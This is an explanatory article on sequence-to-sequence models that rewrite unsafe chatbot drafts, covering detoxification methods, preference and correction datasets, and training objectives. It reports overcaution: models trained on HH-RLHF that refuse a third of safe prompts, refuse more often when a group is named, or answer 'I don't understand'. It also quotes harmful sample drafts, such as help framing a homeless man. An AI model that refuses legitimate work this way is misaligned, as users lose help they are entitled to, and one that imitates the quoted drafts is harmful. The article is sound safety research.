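# Sequence-to-sequence models that rewrite toxic language model outputs into safer responses

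## What does a response rewriter do, and where did the idea come from?

A response rewriter is a language model used only to edit the answers of another language model, called the upstream model. The upstream model drafts a reply to a user's prompt. The rewriter takes the draft, usually together with the prompt, and writes a safer version, which the user sees instead. Rewriters are usually much smaller than the models they correct, and adding one does not change the upstream model.

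Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *SAFECONV*, illustrate the idea with a Chinese-language chatbot. A user writes that Bill ate their donut and that they are going to punch him. The chatbot's draft calls the user a fool and adds that there is no need to go to war over something so trivial. The rewrite replaces the insult with a remark that the user is too impulsive and keeps the rest. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an older remedy, the canned response, where the system discards the draft and changes the subject, for example by asking if the user would like to talk about cats. The canned response is just as safe, but it loses the only useful part of the draft, the advice not to punch Bill.

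### Rude words and dangerous advice

In the donut example, the only problem is one word, but many unsafe drafts are not so simple. It helps to distinguish toxic wording (insults, slurs and swearing) from harmful content, which could hurt someone who believed it or acted on it, even if it is phrased politely.

Two more exchanges from Zhang and colleagues show why the difference matters to a rewriter. In one, a user has lost their wallet and the chatbot tells them they are really stupid. The safe alternative says they are so careless, which makes much the same point with a milder adjective. In the other, a user asks whether there is anything delicious to eat, and the chatbot answers that cockroaches are good. No word in that reply is rude, so the rewriter has to give a different answer, as the human-written alternative does by saying there is plenty of good food. The rewriter also needs the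 question as input, because the same reply would be sound advice for someone feeding a pet lizard.

Serious cases follow the same pattern as the cockroach example. Zhang and colleagues mention replies that agree to suicide or give harmful medical advice, which look safe on the surface but are dangerous given what the user has just written. In *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models*, Njeh, Nakouri and Jaafar (2025) regard two politely worded prompts as risky. One asks whether prisons have emergency exits, and the other asks for a list of reasons why the painkiller Tylenol can be poisonous, which a worried parent might well ask. Whether an answer is harmful depends partly on who is asking and why, which a rewriter cannot look up.

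Some text falls between the two categories. *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) discusses the sentence "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person", which contains no insult but carries a racial stereotype. Changing one word, "white", to "good" removes the stereotype, but a search for swear words would not have found the word to change.

Researchers use "toxicity" for different parts of this range. Njeh and colleagues include both explicit toxicity (bad words) and implicit toxicity (harmful meanings about people or groups). *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) restricts the term to vulgar or profane language and leaves out deep insults and hate towards groups. A good "detoxification" result may therefore show only that a model removes swearing.

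### Sequence-to-sequence models

A sequence-to-sequence model takes one piece of text and produces another. Translation is the classic use, with a French sentence going in and an English one coming out. The model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the input and on what it has written so far. If x is the input and y the output, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

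For a response rewriter, x is the draft, normally with the prompt attached, and y is the safer version.

The original design for such a model is the encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the whole input and turns it into a series of vectors, one per token. The decoder then writes the output, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the relevant vectors at each step. BART and T5, two widely used encoder-decoders, are pre-trained to restore damaged text, for instance text with some of its words masked. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) ran BART on toxic sentences with no further training, and it copied them almost unchanged. This tendency to copy is useful in a rewriter because most of a typical draft should stay the same, so the model only has to learn the exceptions.

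Today's chatbots are mostly decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder and continue whatever text they receive. To make one rewrite a draft, the developer places the user's prompt and the draft at the start of the text, and the model's continuation is the rewrite. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, built their rewriter this way on the decoder-only models Gemma and Llama 2, but still call it a "conditional seq2seq model". The label is fair because the model, like one with a separate encoder, computes the probability of a revised answer given the prompt and draft.

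Decoder-only rewriters tend to be larger than encoder-decoder ones. The base version of BART, an encoder-decoder model, has about 140 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Ji and colleagues' decoder-only rewriters have 2, 7 and 13 billion. The architecture also affects how much training a rewriter needs. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a decoder-only model, an instruction and a few worked examples, and without any further training it beat the best earlier systems on one standard set of toxic sentences.

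*DetoxLLM* (2024) shows both kinds of model rewriting the same sentence, which rudely demands that somebody delete a page and shut up, with the swear word misspelled. A BART model turned it into "Please remove the page and turn off the computer." A model based on the decoder-only LLaMA wrote "Please remove the page and kindly remain silent." Both rewrites are polite, but only LLaMA's keeps the writer's meaning, though one example is weak evidence for comparing architectures.

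### From offensive posts to chatbot answers

The first models of this kind rewrote people's social media posts. Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trained an encoder-decoder to turn offensive Twitter and Reddit posts into inoffensive ones. They thought readers might prefer a cleaned-up post to a deleted one, and that a site about to block a rude post could offer its author a polite version.

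A translation model learns from sentences paired with their translations, but Melnyk and colleagues knew of no dataset that paired offensive posts with inoffensive versions. They had only separate sets of offensive and inoffensive posts, so they trained the model to rewrite an offensive post as an inoffensive one and then turn it back, with a penalty for any difference between the result and the original. This penalty protects the meaning because the model can't recover content in the second rewrite that it lost in the first. A classifier supplied a separate penalty whenever the first rewrite still looked offensive.

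An outside classifier labelled more than 99% of the outputs inoffensive, but this result is weaker evidence than it seems because the same classifier had sorted the posts into offensive and inoffensive sets. The text also often read badly. The model tended to replace swear words with "big", which produced lines like "what big century are you living in?" Melnyk and colleagues concluded that methods of this type handle offence well only when it lies in particular words.

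Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, moved the task to reader comments on news sites and started from T5 instead of an untrained network. They kept the round trip and added a task of repairing corrupted text, like the one in T5's pre-training. Fluency improved a good deal, but human raters judged only 13% of the rewrites successful on civility, fluency and content together, compared with 5–6% for the older systems. In a hand check of 100 outputs, 34% contained invented material.

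Laugier and colleagues describe a failure they call position reversal, in which the rewrite takes the opposite view from the original comment. For example, their model changed "the most idiotic post i have ever read" to "the most important thing i have read on this thread", where a person would have written a polite disagreement. They suspect this happens because most toxic comments in the data are negative, so a model that learns to make comments civil also learns to turn disapproval into approval.

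*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) proposed two further methods, also without paired data, that aimed to edit more precisely. CondBERT finds the toxic words in a sentence and uses BERT, a model that fills in blanks, to replace them with neutral ones. ParaGeDi regenerates the whole sentence with a paraphrasing model and uses small language models trained on toxic and on civil text to steer its word choices towards civil language.

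MaRCo, the method of Hallinan and colleagues, works with three copies of BART: a base model, an "expert" that they trained further on non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" that they trained further on toxic ones. It hides each word of the sentence in turn and compares what the expert and the anti-expert would put in the gap. Where their predictions differ sharply, the word is suspect and MaRCo masks it. To write the new sentence it combines the three models' raw scores for each possible next word,

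softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻),

where z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, the two α's set how hard each of them pulls, and the softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities. The base model sees the original sentence and tends to copy it, so the other two matter mainly where they disagree. Because the method needs no list of bad words, it reaches some of the subtler cases. People rated its rewrites as less toxic than CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as the reverse.

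Later work trained models on paired data. Logacheva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write civil versions of toxic sentences, changing "this moron" to "this person" in a sentence asking why anyone would believe him, for example. They then trained BART on the pairs, as if for translation. In a manual check of 200 test sentences, 76% of BART's rewrites were civil, faithful and fluent, compared with 37% for ParaGeDi and 15% for CondBERT. That gap is large enough to conclude that supervised training works better for this task, and it became the standard method. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the data collection to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, and Dementieva and colleagues added five more languages. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) applied the method to hate speech, training BART on 8,276 pairs that a language model had written.

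Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to chatbots in 2023. Their rewriter is also a BART model, but it reads the user's prompt as well as the unsafe reply. Its training targets are replies that annotators wrote to continue the conversation safely, rather than paraphrases of the unsafe reply. The annotators had to avoid replies that would end the conversation. A version of the rewriter that saw only the reply left more answers unsafe.

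By then developers could also make the chatbots themselves safer by training them on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a reward model, directly raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

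Both methods change the chatbot's own parameters, so only someone with access to those parameters can use them, and they need more resources as the chatbot gets larger. Ji and colleagues presented Aligner as a way to avoid these limits. They estimate that for a chatbot of 70 billion parameters, DPO takes about 11 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter rewriter, and RLHF about 22 times. They also widened the task. Aligner is meant to make answers more helpful and honest as well as less harmful, by keeping what is good in the draft and changing the rest, an approach they call copy and correct.

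Njeh and colleagues combined the two lines of work by training BART on data collected for RLHF. Each example contains two separate answers to the same prompt, one of which a human judge preferred. BART receives the rejected answer as input and is trained to produce the preferred one.

Between 2018 and 2025, the input changed from a person's post to a model's answer, and the aim changed from politer wording to a safer answer. This changed what counts as a faithful rewrite. A person's comment expresses an opinion, and a rewriter that reverses that opinion has failed, however pleasant the result. Some posts cannot be made civil without changing their meaning. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", in which the insult is the message, and they let their workers decline to rewrite such sentences.

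A chatbot's draft has no human author whose opinion must be preserved, so if the draft mocks a user who is stuck on a problem, the rewriter can remove the mockery and help with the problem. This freedom makes more drafts fixable, but it leaves no fixed standard for checking the rewrite. Content preservation, or how much of the draft's meaning survives, is plainly good in the donut example but plainly bad when the draft politely gives dangerous medical advice. A rewriter trained only on rude sentences and their polite paraphrases has not been trained for the second kind of case, because every example kept the message and changed the tone.

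## Where do the training pairs come from, and what do they teach?

A rewriter learns from pairs of texts, with the worse one as input and the better one as target. Developers can get the better text in three ways. They can have a language model answer the same prompt twice and ask a judge which answer is better, which gives a preference pair. They can ask a person or a model to revise a particular draft, which gives a correction pair. Or they can ask for a civil sentence that means the same as a toxic one, which gives a paraphrase pair.

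The choice of training pairs matters because a rewriter learns to imitate the relation between input and target. It can learn from paraphrase pairs to change the tone and keep the message. Correction pairs show which parts of a draft an editor kept and which they replaced. Preference pairs show what a better answer looks like, but the better answer may share nothing with the worse one except the question.

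### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

The best-known set of preference pairs about safety is HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic built it. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies, from the same model or from two different ones, and picked one to continue with. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

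For the helpfulness part, workers asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The "chosen" reply in the harmlessness part is therefore the one the worker judged less harmful and did not pick.

This procedure also made the harmlessness conversations worse as they went on, since each new turn followed the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but thought the data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. They advised others training harmless models to have workers steer conversations in the better direction.

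The full collection has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic gathered it in three batches as its models improved, but 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons come from the first batch, when the only available model had not been trained on human feedback. A developer who trains a safety rewriter on the harmlessness pairs is therefore mostly using a weak early model's answers as targets.

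The two parts also cover different subjects. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that the helpfulness conversations tend to be about topics like cooking, history and holidays. The harmlessness prompts cover racist language, theft, drugs, violence and private information, but some could hardly lead to harm. One worker asked whether time only flows forwards, and another asked what the model would write with alphabet soup.

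### Why "rejected" does not mean toxic and "chosen" does not mean safe

In the helpfulness part of the data, the rejected answer to a cooking question is usually just less useful than the chosen one. A rewriter trained on such pairs learns to make answers more useful but learns little about making them safer.

In the harmlessness part, the main difficulty is that a preference is relative. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

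p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so the probability stays the same if both answers become equally more dangerous. That is fine for a reward model, which only has to rank answers. But a rewriter is trained to reproduce the chosen answer, which works only if that answer is good, not just better than the rejected one.

Chehbouni and colleagues give an example of a pair in which both replies are harmful. A user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man with no alibi. In the chosen reply, the model asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. In the rejected reply, it suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The worker's choice is defensible, but a rewriter trained on this pair would learn to replace one reply that helps frame someone with another that does the same.

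To find out how common such targets are, the auditors read a random tenth of the chosen harmlessness conversations, about 4,200, and sorted them by hand:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer. It might say it did not understand, repeat the question or produce nonsense.
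- 43.7% were harmful.

One of the failures is a reply to a request for perverse words, which reads in full "<one of the words from the list>".

These proportions depend on the auditors' own judgement, and they labelled most conversations only once. When they relabelled 400, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The overall proportions barely changed, though, with acceptable conversations going from 54 to 60 and harmful ones from 162 to 170. The boundary between categories is blurry, but only a very different standard would turn 12% into a majority.

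The failed answers are a particular problem for a rewriter, because "I don't understand the question" is safe, short and easy to learn. Chehbouni and colleagues found a similar problem in three small chatbots, which they trained on the data first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. GPT-2 trained on the whole dataset used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% when trained only on the helpfulness part. The version trained on the whole dataset refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. A Pythia model trained on the full data replied to a question about how to end a contract by saying it did not understand the question.

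Refusals also varied by the group mentioned. Among safe prompts that named a group, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of those mentioning "African American" and 20% of those mentioning "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part, so a model can learn to associate a group's name with harm. When the auditors removed prompts containing such terms, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for another model, OPT, but did not fall for Pythia. These models were chatbots, so the figures do not apply directly to rewriters, but a rewriter that imitates the same chosen answers could learn the same habits.

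### Noisy labels

Some pairs may also be the wrong way round. Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by label quality, and in a check of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unlucky, because their preference model also did worse on it than on the rest of the test data.

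Some often-quoted estimates of label noise come from automatic checks. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that do not fit the rest of the data. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, both labelled by people, and 6% of UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model.

The 39% is probably the share of individual answers that were mislabelled as good or bad, not the share of comparisons that workers got wrong. The count covers 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, so Pan and colleagues seem to have judged each answer separately. A bad answer that a worker correctly preferred to a worse one would then count as mislabelled. The figure therefore overstates the problem for a reward model, but it may be the more relevant number for a rewriter,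 which needs targets that are good in themselves.

Other evidence suggests that the comparisons themselves are noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped some of the labels in several datasets. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF fell towards 50–50 predictions sooner than most of the others, which suggests that its labels were noisier to begin with. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) swapped the labels on preference pairs that looked mislabeled, and the resulting reward model did better on held-out data.

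A wrong label damages a rewriter more directly than a weak target does. If the worker picked the worse answer as the better one, the developer is training the rewriter to make a good draft worse.

### Two answers are not an edit

Even a correctly labelled pair with a safe target teaches little about editing, because neither response is a revision of the other. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, describes each data point as a prompt with two model-generated responses. In the detective example, both replies are about homeless people, but no small change turns one into the other.

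The pairs can look more closely related than they are. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair have much higher cosine similarity than those in other preference datasets. Cosine similarity here compares vectors that represent each text's general meaning, so two answers about the same subject score highly even if one gives instructions and the other refuses. The answers are also about equally long, averaging 73 tokens for the chosen answer and 70 for the rejected one in the training set that Chehbouni and colleagues used. Neither fact shows that the chosen answer kept anything from the rejected one, and training on unrelated pairs does little to teach a rewriter to use the draft.

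HH-Golden, a dataset used in *PLC-DPO* (2026), keeps the HH-RLHF prompts but replaces the preferred answers with higher-quality ones. This should help with the harmful and failed targets, but it makes the pairs even less like edits. The new answer comes from a different source than the rejected one, so the two may differ in style and length as well as safety.

### Separate labels for safety and helpfulness

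A better way to find usable preference pairs is to label each answer's safety separately. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does this for 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts, using both people and AI. Roughly half the answers are unsafe, and each of those has a severity level and at least one of 19 harm categories. The dataset also includes 166,800 preference comparisons, many of which record separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer.

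In their example, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. One answer starts to explain and is judged more helpful, while the other declines and is judged safer. HH-RLHF would record only one winner, depending on which part of the dataset the question was in, but here a developer can look for pairs with an unsafe input and a safe target. The separate helpfulness label also lets the developer prefer targets that offer more than a bare refusal.

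Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF in the check by Pan and colleagues. Part of the gap from HH-RLHF's 39% may arise because PKU-SafeRLHF labels each answer individually, so the label doesn't depend on the answer it was paired with.

PKU-SafeRLHF is still poorly suited to training a rewriter. For each prompt, its makers generated one answer at the model's normal settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. They then kept answers that were good but dissimilar. This variety helps teach a reward model to tell answers apart, but a rewriter needs almost the opposite, a target that keeps the usable parts of the draft.

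### Aligner's corrections

For Aligner, Ji and colleagues built a dataset in which someone had corrected each bad answer. They collected 27,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, conversations shared by ChatGPT users, the instruction data used to train Alpaca, and other sources. Several open models of different sizes and levels of safety training answered the prompts, and filtering left 57,000 question-answer pairs. The final training set has 50,000 triples of question, answer and correction.

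GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, people wrote 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote 7%. Ji and colleagues do not attribute the other 23%, but they say they kept original answers that already met their principles, so the 23% may be those answers. If so, the rewriter learns from nearly a quarter of the data to leave good answers unchanged.

The human annotators first wrote a harmless version of the draft. Then, using the question, the draft and the harmless version, they wrote a final correction that was also helpful. The order matters because the quickest way to make a dangerous answer harmless is to refuse, and in the second step the annotators had to put something useful back.

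The two language models had stricter instructions. They had to act as an answer editor, remove harmful content, add no outside information and make as few changes as possible, leaving the answer unchanged if it was already harmless.

The worked example in those instructions changes more than the instructions ask for. A user who was embarrassed in public wants to know how to embarrass the other person in return. The draft begins sensibly, calling this a vicious cycle and recommending that the user stop dwelling on it, but then suggests messing with the person's things and telling others about their flaws. A minimal edit would delete the second half. The example's edit removes the suggestions but also rewords almost everything else and adds advice about confidence and self-worth. Language models tend to follow examples as well as instructions, so the corrections may well contain more rewriting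 than the instructions call for.

Even so, a rewriter can learn from this set what to keep in a draft and what to change, because whoever wrote the correction had read the draft. It cannot learn this from HH-RLHF. The corrections also address the draft's problem directly, whereas a preferred answer may avoid it by chance.

### SafeConv's written alternatives

Zhang and colleagues paid people to write every target in SafeConv. They started with 160,000 short exchanges from Weibo, a Chinese social network, so the unsafe "responses" are people's posts, although the aim was to correct chatbots. For each exchange, three annotators independently judged whether the response was safe, marked any words that made it unsafe and wrote a safe alternative. SafeConv contains 26,847 unsafe responses, each with marked spans and at least one safe alternative.

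The marked spans are useful because they show whether the problem is a particular phrase or the whole reply. In one exchange, a user says they went to the hospital, and the other person asks if it was to "do a number on" a doctor who had upset them. The annotators marked the threatening phrase, and the alternative asks what the user was going to do there. In other cases they had to mark the whole reply, because it was dangerous only as an answer to the previous message. A rewriter does not need the spans for training, but they could help a developer check whether it changed the right words.

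The annotators agreed fairly well on the safety labels, with an average kappa of 0.61 between pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if any one of the three annotators labeled it unsafe. This rule catches subtle cases that two annotators missed, but it also includes responses that two of the three found acceptable, and a rewriter trained on those may learn to correct too much. People also found subtle cases hard to judge. On the Weibo conversations that had already been cleaned more strictly, a single annotator's labels matched the combined ones with an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 0.84 on the cruder material (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

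The alternatives average about 14 characters or words, depending on which unit the paper uses, against 29 for all responses in the dataset. The comparison is rough because the second figure includes safe responses, but it suggests that annotators often dropped much of the original instead of repairing it. They also treated sensitive topics as unsafe. When a user asks whether China's COVID-19 controls are excessive and the reply agrees that they are, the alternative offers no opinion and suggests changing the subject. This is very similar to the canned response that Zhang and colleagues set out to improve on. A rewriter trained on this pair learns to avoid political opinions just as it learns to avoid insults.

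### Paraphrase pairs, by people and by models

Logacheva and colleagues built ParaDetox, an English dataset, using three crowdsourcing tasks. Workers rewrote toxic sentences, then checked in separate tasks whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic. The dataset covers more than 10,000 toxic sentences, some with several rewrites. In the example about "this moron", the rewrite keeps everything except the insult, so the model gets a clear signal about what to change.

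*MultiParaDetox* applied the same three-task procedure to other languages, but finding and paying suitable workers for each language is slow. Language models can write the civil versions instead, as ChatGPT did for *DetoxLLM* in 2024. For *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models a few examples each and had them rewrite toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian, which produced 16,000 pairs. Rewriters trained on these pairs did better than those trained on the human-written pairs of *MultiParaDetox*, even when training data was limited.

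*LLM in the Loop* repeated the ParaDetox procedure with GPT-4o-mini in place of the crowdworkers and found that the model did about as well as people. It then used the model on hate speech to build ParaDeHate, a set of 8,276 pairs. There is now little reason to pay people to write pairs for ordinary rudeness, especially as models have improved a great deal since those experiments.

Hate speech is harder to pair with a safe paraphrase, for the same reason as posts whose message is the insult itself. However skilled the writer, a polite rewrite of a sentence that calls some group inferior either remains hateful or no longer means the same thing.

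### Filtering the pairs

A developer training a safety rewriter should check that each pair, whatever its source, has an unsafe input and a safe target, and that the two are related. Some dataset makers have already done more of this checking than others.

| Dataset | Input unsafe? | Target safe? | Related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No label | No label, and often not | Same prompt, separate answers |
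| PKU-SafeRLHF | Labelled | Labelled | Same prompt, answers selected to differ |
| Aligner | Mixed, with some drafts already good | Corrected to written principles | Written from the draft |
| SafeConv | At least one of three annotators thought so | Written to be safe | Written for the same conversation |
| ParaDetox | Toxic sentences | Checked by workers | Checked by workers |

HH-RLHF is much smaller after these checks. Most of the helpfulness part is removed because its rejected answers are usually just less helpful, not unsafe. If 11.8% of the roughly 42,000 chosen harmlessness conversations are acceptable, about 5,000 pairs are left, which is fewer than ParaDeHate has. Checking whether the rejected answers are unsafe and related to the chosen ones could reduce that number further.

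The checks also need to catch targets that are safe but useless. A toxicity classifier would pass "I don't understand the question" because it isn't toxic. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on conversations they had labeled by hand as acceptable, unhelpful or harmful. It correctly identified 81% of the harmful conversations and 79% of the unhelpful ones, but only 52% of the acceptable ones, which are the ones a developer wants to keep. They also tried prompting Llama 3 70B, but found the results too noisy to use. Current models would probably do better, but a developer would still want to check a sample by hand.

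SafeConv shows how badly a classifier can perform on data from a different source than its training data. To find unsafe exchanges, Zhang and colleagues first trained a classifier on English toxic comments translated into Chinese. It scored 88% on a test set of the same kind, but when they used it to select exchanges for annotation, the annotators found only 17% of the responses unsafe. People made the final labels. One of the researchers checked 100 exchanges from each batch of 10,000 and sent the batch back if more than 5% had errors.

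Relatedness is the hardest of the three to check automatically. Similarity of meaning is a weak test, as the HH-RLHF pairs show. A developer could instead require the input and target to share a certain proportion of their words, which would favour pairs that look like real edits. But a strict threshold would remove many of the most serious cases, because a good reply to someone asking for poison should share very little with a draft that explains how to get it. The remaining pairs would mostly be ones where only an insult was replaced. Loosening the threshold would keep more of the serious cases, but it would also let in pairs where the target ignores a draft that was mostly fine.

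## How is the rewriter trained?

Training a rewriter is mostly ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer adjusts a pre-trained model's parameters to make the better text of each pair more probable as output. The details of training affect how likely the rewriter is to copy the draft and how often it produces a refusal instead of a rewrite.

### The plain BART recipe

The simplest version is the one that Njeh and colleagues used to train BART on HH-RLHF:

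1. **Extract the responses.** Each HH-RLHF record stores two whole conversations as text. A regular expression (a search pattern) finds the markers that open an assistant's turn and cuts out the replies.
2. **Tokenise.** BART's tokeniser splits each reply into tokens and replaces them with ID numbers. The training code then groups the pairs into batches.
3. **Encode the rejected reply.** Its tokens go into BART's encoder.
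4. **Compute the loss on the chosen reply.** The decoder predicts the chosen reply one token at a time. The loss is high where it gave the correct token a low probability, and an optimiser changes the weights to reduce it.

The extraction step is easy to get wrong. The two conversations in a record are normally identical up to the final reply, so a pattern that extracts an earlier reply produces two identical texts, which teaches the model to copy its input. Njeh and colleagues describe their pattern only in general terms.

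Anyone repeating the training also has to guess the settings. Njeh and colleagues list the number of epochs (passes through the data), batch sizes, warm-up steps, weight decay and gradient accumulation as things to configure, but give no values. Their list omits the learning rate, which is usually the most important setting.

The stated aim is to train BART to prefer non-toxic responses over toxic ones, but the loss doesn't compare two responses. Unlike DPO, it doesn't directly lower the probability of generating the rejected reply, which is used only as an input. BART can learn to avoid text like the rejected replies only by learning to produce text like the chosen ones.

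### The objective, token by token

Let q be the user's prompt, d the draft and c the correction, and let μ(c | q, d) be the probability that the rewriter gives to c. Ji and colleagues trained Aligner to minimise

L = −E[log μ(c | q, d)],

where E is the average over the training set. The BART recipe has the same form, with the chosen reply as c and no q. Since the model writes one token at a time, the log-probability of the whole correction is a sum over its tokens:

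log μ(c | q, d) = log μ(c₁ | q, d) + log μ(c₂ | c₁, q, d) + log μ(c₃ | c₁, c₂, q, d) + …

Suppose a correction changes two tokens in a 20-token reply and keeps the rest, much like replacing "fool" in the donut example. A rewriter that already copies well might give each copied token a probability of 0.98 but each new token only 0.05. The loss is then −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, for each copied token and −ln 0.05, or about 3, for each new one. The 18 copied tokens add up to 0.36 and the two new ones to 6, so 94% of the loss comes from the edit. Training therefore concentrates on the words that need to change, even though nobody has marked them.

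This works only if the target is an edit of the input. When the two are separate answers, as in HH-RLHF, nearly every token in the target is new. The loss is spread over the whole reply, and reducing it trains the model to copy less.

During training, the decoder predicts each token using the correct earlier tokens of the target, even where it would have generated different ones. In use, it continues from the tokens it has already generated. A rewriter that begins with "I'm sorry, but" will therefore usually go on to refuse, because the training replies that began this way were refusals.

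### The prompt belongs in the input

Njeh and colleagues do not mention the prompt as part of the input. They write that the finished model gives a safe answer based on the user's query, but a model trained without the prompt would have to guess the query from the draft.

Sometimes it could. A draft that starts with "The best way to pick a lock is" gives the question away, but "Why not?", an example from Zhang and colleagues, does not. As a reply to "Shall we get pizza?" it needs no correction, but as a reply to "Should I drive home after six beers?" it could get someone killed. A rewriter that sees only the reply has to treat the two cases alike. The best it can learn is an average over all the prompts that might have led to the draft:

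p(c | d) = Σ p(q | d) × p(c | q, d), summed over prompts q.

This average favours corrections that fit almost any prompt, such as a refusal or a change of subject.

The prompt is easy to include in the rewriter's input. Zhang and colleagues joined the prompt and the unsafe reply with a separator token and fed both to BART's encoder. Ji and colleagues used a text template for Aligner, since their models are decoder-only. The template contains the instruction "Editing the following Question-Answer pair to make it more helpful and harmless", followed by the question and the draft answer, and the model is trained to produce the correction. They point out that this differs by one line from ordinary fine-tuning code, which puts only the question in the template and uses the answer as the target.

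The template has room for one question. In a longer conversation, the message that makes "Why not?" dangerous may be several turns back, so a developer would have to include the earlier turns. Ji and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work.

### When one draft has several possible corrections

Even with the prompt, a draft usually has more than one good correction. SafeConv keeps every safe alternative its annotators wrote, so the same draft can appear in training with several targets.

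Suppose the target for a certain kind of draft is a refusal in 40% of cases, one helpful redirection in 30%, and a different one in the other 30%. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so a well-trained rewriter gives the refusal 0.4 and each redirection 0.3. If the developer then has it always output the most likely reply, it refuses every time, although 60% of the targets were redirections. The model has learned the data correctly, and the problem comes from how the output is chosen.

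Real data probably makes this worse, because refusals tend to be worded more alike than redirections. If the 60% were spread evenly over twenty redirections, each would have a probability of 3%, and the refusal would be the most likely reply even if it made up 5% of the targets.

The result also depends on how the model picks its words. Sampling at the model's own probabilities would give redirections 60% of the time. A lower temperature favours the most likely option. At 0.3, the setting Ji and colleagues used to run Aligner, the refusal's share would rise from 40% to about 57% if the three replies each began with a different word. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, would then produce the refusal, but if both redirections began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 0.6 and the model would start a redirection.

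Removing needless refusals from the training targets is safer than changing how the model decodes. It works under any decoding method, while random sampling will sometimes pick a bad correction.

### Aligner's upper bound

Ji and colleagues justify their objective by treating the upstream model and the rewriter as one system. Let π(d | q) be the probability that the upstream model answers prompt q with draft d. The system could arrive at a correction c from many different drafts, so its overall probability of producing c is

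π′(c | q) = Σ μ(c | q, d) × π(d | q), summed over all possible drafts d.

No term in this sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the one term for the draft that is actually in the dataset. Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−log π′(c | q) ≤ −log μ(c | q, d) − log π(d | q).

Averaged over the dataset, the left side is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which a developer would minimise to make the whole system answer q with c. The first term on the right is the rewriter's loss. The second depends only on the upstream model, so training the rewriter cannot change it. Reducing the rewriter's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the fine-tuning loss.

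The bound may be far above the true value because it includes only one of the drafts that could have led to c. By Bayes' rule, the gap is −log p(d | q, c), which is larger when the draft is harder to guess from the prompt and the correction. Suppose the draft has ten places where the upstream model was equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and these choices don't affect the correction. Then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, drafts lead to the same correction, and the gap is ln 1,024, or about 6.9. With a hundred such places, the gap is about 69, which is a factor of about 10³⁰ in probability. The gap is much smaller when the correction copies most of the draft, because the draft is then easy to guess.

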